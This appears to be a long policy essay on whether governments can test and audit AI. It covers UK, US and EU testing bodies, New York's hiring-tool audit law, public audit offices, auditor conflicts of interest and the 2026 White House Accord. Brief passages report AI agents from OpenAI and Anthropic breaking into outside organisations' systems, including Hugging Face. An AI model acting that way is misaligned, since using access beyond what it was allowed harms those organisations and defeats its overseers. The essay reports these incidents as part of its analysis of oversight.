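Egan and colleagues also reported that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025, or 32,000 times CAISSI's yearly allocation. This ratio overstates how hard the task is, because much of that money goes on infrastructure that testers don't need to match. Zero Energy gives a better idea of what testing costs. If the medians are typical, the 23 successful runs used about $7,000 of model time. The main expense was the five months of skilled work beforehand.

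White-box analysis of a large model would require more computing power. According to the CNAS report, 74.4% of the world's computing power is in the United States, and the private sector owns almost 94% of that share. A government that wanted to do this analysis on a large scale would therefore have to build its own data centres, rent space in someone else's, or insist on using the developer's. The AI Office can at least require access to a model, and where that access runs through the developer's systems, the developer's computers will run much of the analysis.

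### Access by consent in Britain and the United States

AISI needs developers' consent to access their models because it has no legal power to make them share. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its arrangement with the laboratories has come under threat. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions, the minister described its job as scientific research. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* also records her view that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

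Government testers have gained substantial access through voluntary cooperation so far. According to Constantin, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release. This is far more access than a paying customer gets. Engineers may also be more forthcoming when cooperation is voluntary, whereas a formal legal demand goes to the company's lawyers.

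Companies' goodwill may last only while they have little to lose. A company loses little when testers find a flaw that it can fix before launch, but it could lose a great deal if a finding delayed the launch or became evidence in a lawsuit. Egan and colleagues similarly expect voluntary sharing in the United States to prove insufficient as transparency becomes more burdensome. AISI had no power of its own to make OpenAI delay GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI launched the model in November, and AISI published its results on 1 December.

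Consent matters less for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters. A government with enough computing power can examine these models' internals without the developer's permission. AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The government would learn what a model of roughly that strength can do, but not how OpenAI's newest model behaves when it identifies a situation as a possible test.

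In the United States, leading companies agreed under President Biden to share details of their models with the centre voluntarily. President Trump's accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. He called for "tremendous self-policing", and as of the Associated Press report, his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Egan and colleagues had suggested that the White House science office draft a plan for compulsory information-sharing and tests of dangerous abilities, ready for use if voluntary arrangements failed. They also asked Congress to protect whistleblowers at AI companies.

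A bill before Congress, proposed by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner on 24 September 2026, would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A single violation lasting a year would cost a company up to about $91 million. That is more than AISI spends in a year, but a company investing tens of billions could afford it.

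### What the EU AI Office can do, and what it has done

The EU does not need a developer's consent to test its models. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Yicai, a Chinese business news service, set out the main powers that month. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the AI Office demand technical documents and information, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and require access where necessary, and Article 93 lets it order a developer to take corrective measures. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

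The Commission can also take a model off the market. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls a recall the Act's strongest measure and notes that the Commission had not previously raised it in public over specific incidents.

The only power the Office is reported to have used so far is its power to request information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began. He writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then. Developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most powerful models, received extra questions. Mills gives the date as 1 September and reports that the requests went to more than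 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright.

In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, links them to two incidents that summer in which the companies' AI agents got into outside organisations' systems. According to that report, the Office sent the requests after judging the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient. This is a modest but concrete example of what legal power adds. A body that depends on goodwill can ask for more when it finds a company's account too thin, but it has no fine to threaten if the company declines. (Legal experts dispute whether the Act reaches these incidents at all.)

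The powers are only four months old, and asking for documents is a natural way to start. But it means nobody knows whether the evaluation unit could test a frontier model against its developer's wishes. Such a developer might supply thousands of pages and carefully limited access, and staff would have to work out what was missing.

Outside help could make up for some of the staff shortage. In August the Office opened channels for complaints from the public, for complaints from companies that build on another company's model, and for confidential tips from people who work with developers. An inspector can learn from a good tip which document to ask for. A tip could have helped the EU in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the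 EU had learned of the break-in from a corporate blog post.

### Independence and publication

None of the three bodies is independent of its government. AISI answers to ministers, and the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also makes trade and industrial policy. A decision to recall an American model would therefore be political as well as technical, however good the evidence.

In the United States, the government's AI testers are moving closer to politicians. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information on 12 October that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to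 help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had begun reporting informally to an office of the White House. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there.

Critics fear that the White House will politicise judgements about matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and might alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being close to the president could give the tiny division more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, because a centre with ten times the staff but no freedom to publish would be more useful to the president and less useful to everyone else.

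CAISSI also had limited independence to lose. It was already part of a department whose head serves at the president's pleasure, and on Gadinis's account of *Trump v. Slaughter*, an agency designed to be independent would not have been much safer from political control. That reasoning also applies to the Schatz–Warner board. The change is that fewer people now stand between a test result and someone with a political reason to suppress it.

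The optimists will have a better case if CAISSI starts publishing reports critical of American companies. It used to release reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, but it stopped, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It stopped before the reported move to the White House, so the move cannot have been the cause, although White House officials may already have been involved in running the centre. As of November CAISSI had not resumed publishing, and its budget was still $10 million.

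The silence also makes CAISSI's skill hard to judge. Brundage and colleagues credited it and AISI with finding safety issues before release, but that evidence is about CAISSI's staff before the departures and two changes of director.

AISI publishes far more. Its 2026 output includes Zero Energy, with the setup error, and an evaluation of GPT-5.5, which dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises. Its study of how AI models persuade people appeared in the journal *Science*. On 29 November it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*), and his office published it that afternoon. This was admirably open, but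 the decision was the prime minister's, and a successor could withhold a letter they disliked.

The British government also has growing ties to the companies. AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. The government is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The lab is separate from AISI's testing, but the companies' contribution, which may be twice the government's own, gives the government another reason to stay on good terms with them.

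The AI Office has told the public about its requests. But Cornelißen notes that the Commission declined to comment when journalists asked which versions of the models were available in the EU.

### Would more engineers solve the problem?

More engineers would probably help the AI Office most. It already has the right to demand access, but its small evaluation unit limits how many models it can examine in a year. Hiring takes time and the office must compete with private salaries, but AISI's record suggests that a public body can recruit engineers.

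AISI would gain more from a change in the law than from more staff. Another 50 engineers could build the next cyber range sooner, but they could not test a model that its developer refused to share. Parliament could give AISI a right of access to models before release and a duty to publish. Companies might become less forthcoming once cooperation was compulsory, so a sensible law would probably leave room for voluntary sharing beyond the minimum.

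CAISI's problems are financial and political. Congress could fund more staff and computers fairly quickly, perhaps with industry support, since OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. But more funding would not prevent the administration from dismissing another director within days, as it has already done once, and a larger staff still could not publish anything without permission.

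Government testers also face technical limits. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI told the prime minister in a letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. The companies have more staff, more computers and complete access to their own models, but they don't have that proof either, so putting them in charge of testing would not provide it.

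## What happened when ordinary regulators and audit offices examined AI in use?

Most people meet AI when they apply for a job or a benefit, and never deal with the kind of model that AISI tests on its cyber ranges. The officials who oversee these hiring and benefits systems mostly work in consumer departments and audit offices. New York City has the longest record of such oversight. In July 2023 it became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and academics, civil-liberties researchers and state auditors have since checked how well its law works.

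### What New York's law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to help an employer screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. An employer using such a tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Its guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), bars auditors who work for the employer or the software vendor, helped develop the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The department doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them.

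*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the calculation with a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and dividing the lower by the higher gives women an "impact ratio" of 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median.

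The median can be a poor substitute for the employer's real cut-off. Suppose the retailer with the hiring tool interviews only the top tenth of applicants. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the audit will show a perfect ratio of 1, even if all 20 people in the top tenth are men. The required audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would detect the tool's treatment of employment gaps only indirectly, for instance if more women than men had taken time off to raise children.

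Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark. Under it, an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. The law's supporters hoped that applicants would read the results and that employers would choose fairer software in response.

### How employers decide that the law does not apply

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the department's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out, a company that weighs an AI analysis of a candidate's voice equally with a couple of other factors is exempt.

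So whether the law covers a piece of software depends on how managers use it. While the retailer's managers read the rejected applications and treated the score as one factor among several, they could say that the law did not apply. Once they stopped reading those applications in February, they were relying on the score alone, and the law applied. Nobody outside the company would have known about the change. Applicants would not have known to complain, because an employer that believes it is exempt sends no notice.

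Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, examined the law from a job applicant's side. In late 2023 they had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each site. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

These figures don't show the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, or may have sent their notices by email. The sample also over-represented companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the law had been in force for only a few months. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted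 an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered.

Employers also have a financial reason to post nothing. A single violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500, whereas a published audit showing bias could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, the four-fifths rule's threshold. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This is consistent with employers hiding bad results, though it doesn't prove that they do.

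### What the published audits were worth

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 from 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, but such software does not always include a tool that the law covers. Of the audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier study than it appears to, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

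In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the ratios were calculated without those people. Leaving them out can make a large difference to the ratio. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9, and another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. If those 100 were all women and the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate for women would be 45 out of 200, or 22.5%, and the ratio would be 0.45. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.45.

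Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds of this kind and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

The law lets auditors use "test data" if an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such an audit can't show how the software treats applicants, but it may have been legal, because the department had set no requirements for test data. Someone with basic statistical training could have pointed out this gap when the department was writing its rules.

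### The city's inspectors and the state's auditors

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Hoodline (2026) reports that the city department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time.

The auditors tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's general helpline. Three-quarters of their test calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In one call, an operator told the auditor to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. A lack of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying.

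The most useful part of the review is a direct comparison. The department had checked 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff went through the same sample and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list what these involved: the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. (Their firm, DCI, sells audits under the law. Gerchick and colleagues found that different employers had posted what looked like the same DCI results, which the law can allow because employers may pool their data.)

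Checking whether an employer has posted the required summary takes almost no statistical knowledge, though judging an audit's methods takes some. According to the Comptroller, the department also did not use its own "Enforcement Workbook" for these reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have. The comparison is therefore better evidence of carelessness than of missing skill. However, the violations counted are only *potential* ones, which the city has not fully investigated. The sample also included only companies that had published something, so the comparison does not cover the many employers that had published nothing.

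Sources differ on how far the department could have pursued those employers. Wright and colleagues say that Local Law 144 gives it no proactive investigatory powers. The Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. These accounts are compatible if the powers come from the department's general authority. If so, the department could have demanded records from a sample of silent employers at any time.

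The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources kept it to a mainly complaint-driven approach. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including asking the technology office for help and having employers demonstrate their tools. But it declined to look into why complaints were so few or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, which leaves the largest gap in the system unaddressed.

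City politics have changed since then. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. In October, Levine set out an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, and a pending bill would create an office with its own online complaint portal. The portal would help people who already suspect that software rejected them, but to reach those who don't, Levine would have to subpoena employers that claim to be exempt.

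The city's oversight of its own AI use has the same weakness. City & State (2026) reported in August that the State Comptroller had criticised the city for relying on its agencies to self-report which AI tools they use.

### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

National audit offices have one advantage over New York's department, which is that they audit public bodies, and these can't easily declare themselves exempt. In 2022, for example, the Netherlands Court of Audit published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*. The nine ranged from simple rules to more complex predictive models, so not all of them involved machine learning.

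The auditors applied a framework the Court had published the year before. It covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls such as limits on who can log in and make changes, and it considers ethics in each area. Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks including poor control over the algorithm's performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access.

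An ordinary IT auditor can check access to a system by comparing the list of accounts with the list of people who need one. Finding privacy failures requires someone who knows data-protection law. Bias is harder to audit, but part of the work is easy. One of the six was the police's Crime Anticipation System, which predicts where and when crimes are likely. The Court found that the police had not checked it for bias, which an auditor can discover by asking to see the check. Finding out whether the system *is* biased requires statistical skill and careful thought about the data, because police records show where officers looked for crime as well as where it happened.

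The Court's follow-up work suggests that one good audit did not change practice across government. In *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), it counted 433 AI systems at 70 public organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only about 5% of the systems appeared in the government's public register of algorithms.

### Twelve audit offices compare notes

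Few other countries had examined their algorithms this closely by May 2024, when a larger group of audit offices began a joint project. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), published in March by the European organisation of national audit offices, covers Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. Israel's office led the work. The participants voted to examine nine topics: national strategy, budgets, regulatory guidelines, infrastructure, information security, data, government projects, staff, and software for local languages. They then drew up more than 92 questions, though not every office got answers to all of them.

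This audit mainly examined whether governments were prepared for AI, so it doesn't give a pass rate to compare with the Dutch result. Governments had created institutions faster than working rules. Every country reported a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines, and fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget. When ministries measured their AI projects' performance, they often focused more on efficiency than on risk or service quality. Governments often had ethical principles but no consistent, testable checks.

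All twelve countries reported a shortage of AI experts, which is the best support in this material for the claim that governments lack competence. But the finding covers the whole labour market for AI skills, not just regulators, and a ministry that wants a bigger budget has an incentive to report a shortage. Even so, the audit offices warn that when governments can't keep people in key oversight roles, they may come to depend more on outside providers.

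EUROSAI's foreword sets a goal that audit offices "must be equipped to audit AI with confidence", and it lists a shared understanding of that need among the project's main benefits. The participants' meetings included introductions to AI tools for auditors and a talk on Norway's audit of AI in its central government. Using AI in an audit is a different skill from auditing AI, but learning it is a place to start for an office that is new to both.

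### Are the EU's national authorities ready?

Eight of those twelve countries belong to the EU, where the AI Act leaves most enforcement against everyday systems to national authorities, while the EU AI Office handles general-purpose models. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, a body that checks products already on sale, and must give it enough money and enough staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. For systems the Act treats as "high-risk", which include hiring tools, these authorities will be able to demand technical documentation and, where that and other checks are not enough, source code. These powers are much stronger than those in Local Law 144.

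Many governments missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Three months earlier, supervisors and researchers had met in Paris to discuss how such bodies could gain the skills they needed, as part of an EU-funded project with the Dutch digital infrastructure authority. In the resulting collection, UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute argues that officials can't supervise AI the way they supervise aircraft, because its behaviour emerges from data and keeps changing. He wants specialist units to monitor systems continuously, and suggests that new authorities start by choosing people to lead oversight and building a library of past cases.

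The library is a sensible and cheap idea. But New York's department failed because it was bad at answering the phone and reading documents, not because hiring software behaves unpredictably. A new European authority could fail in the same way while it waits for its monitoring unit. EUROSAI likewise found that countries expected the AI Act to bring heavy demands and strain their capacity.

These authorities now have more time. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

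For hiring tools, that is a delay of 16 months. An authority that uses the time to recruit and train inspectors will benefit, but finance ministries may postpone the funding along with the duties. Data-protection and employment law still apply, but companies don't yet have to produce the documents the Act will require, so inspectors will have little to practise on. The original Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. If that cut-off moves with the duties, every hiring tool sold during the delay could escape the rules until its next major redesign.

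New York's experience also suggests that European authorities could start by checking which systems developers have exempted from the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Act lets a developer conclude that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. This exemption resembles New York's "substantially assist" test but is tighter. It is not available for systems that profile people, which should include most tools that rank job applicants, and the developer has to document its reasoning and show it to the authority on request. An authority could ask for those documents even if it had no machine-learning engineers.

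### How much of this was a lack of expertise?

If New York's department had hired five machine-learning engineers in 2023, they would probably have objected to random test data and to the use of the median, and they would have noticed how many applicants were missing from the calculations. Their expertise would have helped most while the department was still writing its rules. Once it had decided not to set requirements for test data, an engineer who spotted a worthless audit might have had no violation to report.

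The same engineers could not have fixed the helpline, or made an employer publish an audit when the law let the employer decide that it was exempt. The department made that weakness in the law worse by being reluctant to use the powers it had. It already had a workbook and access to technical colleagues for checking the 32 companies, but used neither. It blamed a lack of resources for its reliance on complaints, which may be fair, but people who can read an audit report and make phone calls are much easier to hire than machine-learning engineers.

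This evidence is limited because auditors find only the kinds of failure that their methods can detect. The Comptroller's staff relied on interviews, documents and test calls, and the twelve European offices relied largely on questionnaires, so they mostly found bad administration. Neither method would have revealed a subtle bias in a hiring tool if detecting it required careful testing. The Dutch auditors came closest to such testing because they examined particular algorithms, which required a wider range of skills.

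## Can private auditors or company staff acting for the regulator fill the gap?

A government that can't hire enough specialists can rely on those working elsewhere in two ways. It can require companies to bring in private auditors, as New York City does for hiring software. Or it can delegate, authorising some of a company's own employees to carry out official checks on the regulator's behalf, as the United States has done with aircraft for decades. Private auditors depend on the company for access, while delegated employees already have access but are checking their own employer.

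### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Suppose the law requires the software firm with the hiring tool to commission an audit every year and lets it choose the auditor. The job applicants who most need an honest report have no say in that choice. If an auditor reports that the tool mistreats people with employment gaps, the firm may hire someone else the next year. If lenient auditors keep their clients and strict ones lose them, the market will gradually fill with lenient auditors. This can happen without bribery, and the auditors may all sincerely believe they are being fair.

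Auditors have reputations to protect, but bad audits damage a reputation only if somebody discovers them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 over its work for the energy company Enron, after Enron's investors had lost their money.

Economists have tested what happens when the audited firm loses control of the auditor. Under a court order of 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat made many polluting factories hire private auditors, who measured the factories' emissions and reported to the state's pollution control board. From 2009 to 2011, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a randomised trial with the board at 473 plants, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half the plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

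- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate high enough to cover a proper audit.
- They sent engineers from independent technical colleges back to some of the plants to repeat the measurements, which they called back-checks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Their readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

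Some auditors worked in both groups at once and reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had changed the terms, so they already knew how to take an accurate reading. The trial doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them largely as a package. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015, but a government that copied only that part might not get the same results.

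### What carries over to AI

AI auditing has the same conflict of interest. A developer that selects and pays its auditor has the same hold over that auditor as a Gujarati factory owner did, and probably a stronger one, because there are so few developers. Losing one of six AI companies as a client removes a sixth of the auditor's market, whereas an auditor who lost one of 473 plants could look for another.

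Back-checks are harder to apply to AI. The Gujarati engineers could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. Language models have no agreed measure of safety, so two competent, honest auditors might disagree. But a second team could still establish some facts, including whether the developer ran the promised tests on the version it released and whether the first auditor reported the results correctly.

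AI audits are easier to back-check than emissions audits in one respect, because a developer can store an exact copy of a model, while emissions change from day to day. If the first auditor records every prompt and setting, a second team can run the same tests months later and see whether it gets a similar failure rate. This only works if someone requires the developer to keep the copy, along with the filters and other software around it.

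The expected penalty from a back-check also has to exceed the value of the client. Suppose a regulator repeats one audit in five and catches half of the falsified results it rechecks, so a dishonest auditor has a 10% chance of exposure. If an honest report would lose the auditor a contract worth $2 million, exposure has to cost more than $20 million to make falsifying the report unprofitable. Losing a licence might cost that much, but a small fine would not. But a regulator with only a few developers to cover could back-check all of them every year.

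Random assignment would stop auditors from winning next year's contract by writing a favourable report. They might still have reason to please the developer if they also sell it consulting services or hope for a job there. A new auditor each year would also need weeks to understand a large developer's systems, whereas an auditor can learn a factory's layout in a morning.

Finally, the pollution fell because the factories had reason to fear the board, which could close them. An honest audit of an AI company will not have the same effect unless someone can act on its findings.

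### When Boeing's engineers worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to delegate some of its work to manufacturers' employees. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. For years the FAA had appointed individual engineers at manufacturers, who drew their salary from the company but answered to the agency for their official work. In 2009 it moved Boeing to a newer system in which the company selected and managed these people, whom it called authorised representatives. Boeing's delegated unit had about 1,500 people, including the representatives, and the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50.

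The FAA began the 737 MAX project by delegating 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to a 2020 timeline from the Transportation Department's inspector general. The aircraft had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any command from the pilot. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor activated MCAS, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

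The low-risk classification that Reuel and colleagues describe was based on an early version of MCAS, which operated only at high speed and moved the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents explaining the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements said they did not. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, concluded that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that weren't in contact with each other.

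Boeing's authorised representatives could have told the FAA more about MCAS. In its final report of September 2020, the House transportation committee described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four representatives knew about the session, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 another representative agreed with a plan to avoid describing MCAS to outsiders as a new function, because that might lead to more scrutiny and more required pilot training. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

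A lack of expertise at the FAA was only part of the problem. The agency had engineers who could have seen the danger of relying on one sensor without any new science, but they lacked a complete description of the system and a reason to ask for one. Still, a regulator needs expertise to notice that a description is incomplete, and its staff may lose that expertise as they hand over more of the work.

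A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary supported delegation, reporting in January 2020 that the system was appropriate and effective and recommending improvements. Delegation had also coincided with an exceptionally safe period for American airlines. This is a fair defence of delegation in general, but it does not excuse an arrangement in which the company managed the people who were supposed to report on it.

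Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now approves the company's representatives individually, and they can speak to its staff directly. The Act penalises managers who interfere with them. It also requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and restricts delegation of critical design features until the FAA has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

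These reforms have not removed the conflict. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the Act found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against its representatives, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and layoffs. The FAA also took back some of the work in 2019, when it stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. It did not let the company issue any of them again until September 2025, and then only on alternate weeks.

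The one real attraction of delegation for AI is that a developer's own engineers can inspect a model's internals without sending a valuable file to anyone else. But delegated staff need an agency that can select them, protect them and recheck their work. The FAA had decades of experience and its own engineers, and it still missed the change to MCAS. An American AI testing centre with $10 million a year would start from a much weaker position.

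AI companies already have internal safety teams. These teams do useful work, but they act for the company and have no official authority or duty to a government agency. The EU's AI Act goes a little further for most high-risk uses, including hiring. It requires developers to assess their own systems and sign a declaration that authorities can check later.

### The White House Accord

President Trump made a version of the competence argument when he announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He proposed self-policing with outside auditors. Mascellino lists the signatories as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon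 Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

The two-page accord describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including the risk that they break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and oversees the fixes.

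The structure is sensible and familiar from corporate finance. The fourth layer matters because auditors who report only to the executives they criticise can't expect much help from them. But the accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories agreed only that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

It also had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board oversight is softer. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*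 quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have its independent committee meet by the same date.

The companies will therefore hire their auditors up to a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will judge them against. That gap is harmless in itself, since an auditor can spend January learning how the company works. A larger problem is that each company writes its own standards and the audits have no deadline for completion, so a company could meet every deadline it does have while setting undemanding standards and never finishing an audit.

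Desai also warns that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. An auditor might accept a narrow assignment, do it well and publish a favourable report, which customers then mistake for a general endorsement. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. These rules would not require a government to test a model, but someone would have to enforce them.

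### State laws that require or mention outside audits

State law is binding but so far requires little outside auditing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and disclose to what extent they used third-party evaluators. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, in its amended form, is similar and takes effect in January 2027.

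Illinois's SB 315 goes further by providing for third-party audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a bill in Congress, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists SB 315 with the California and New York laws as state frontier-safety statutes that the bill targets. The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations of this kind on developers.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

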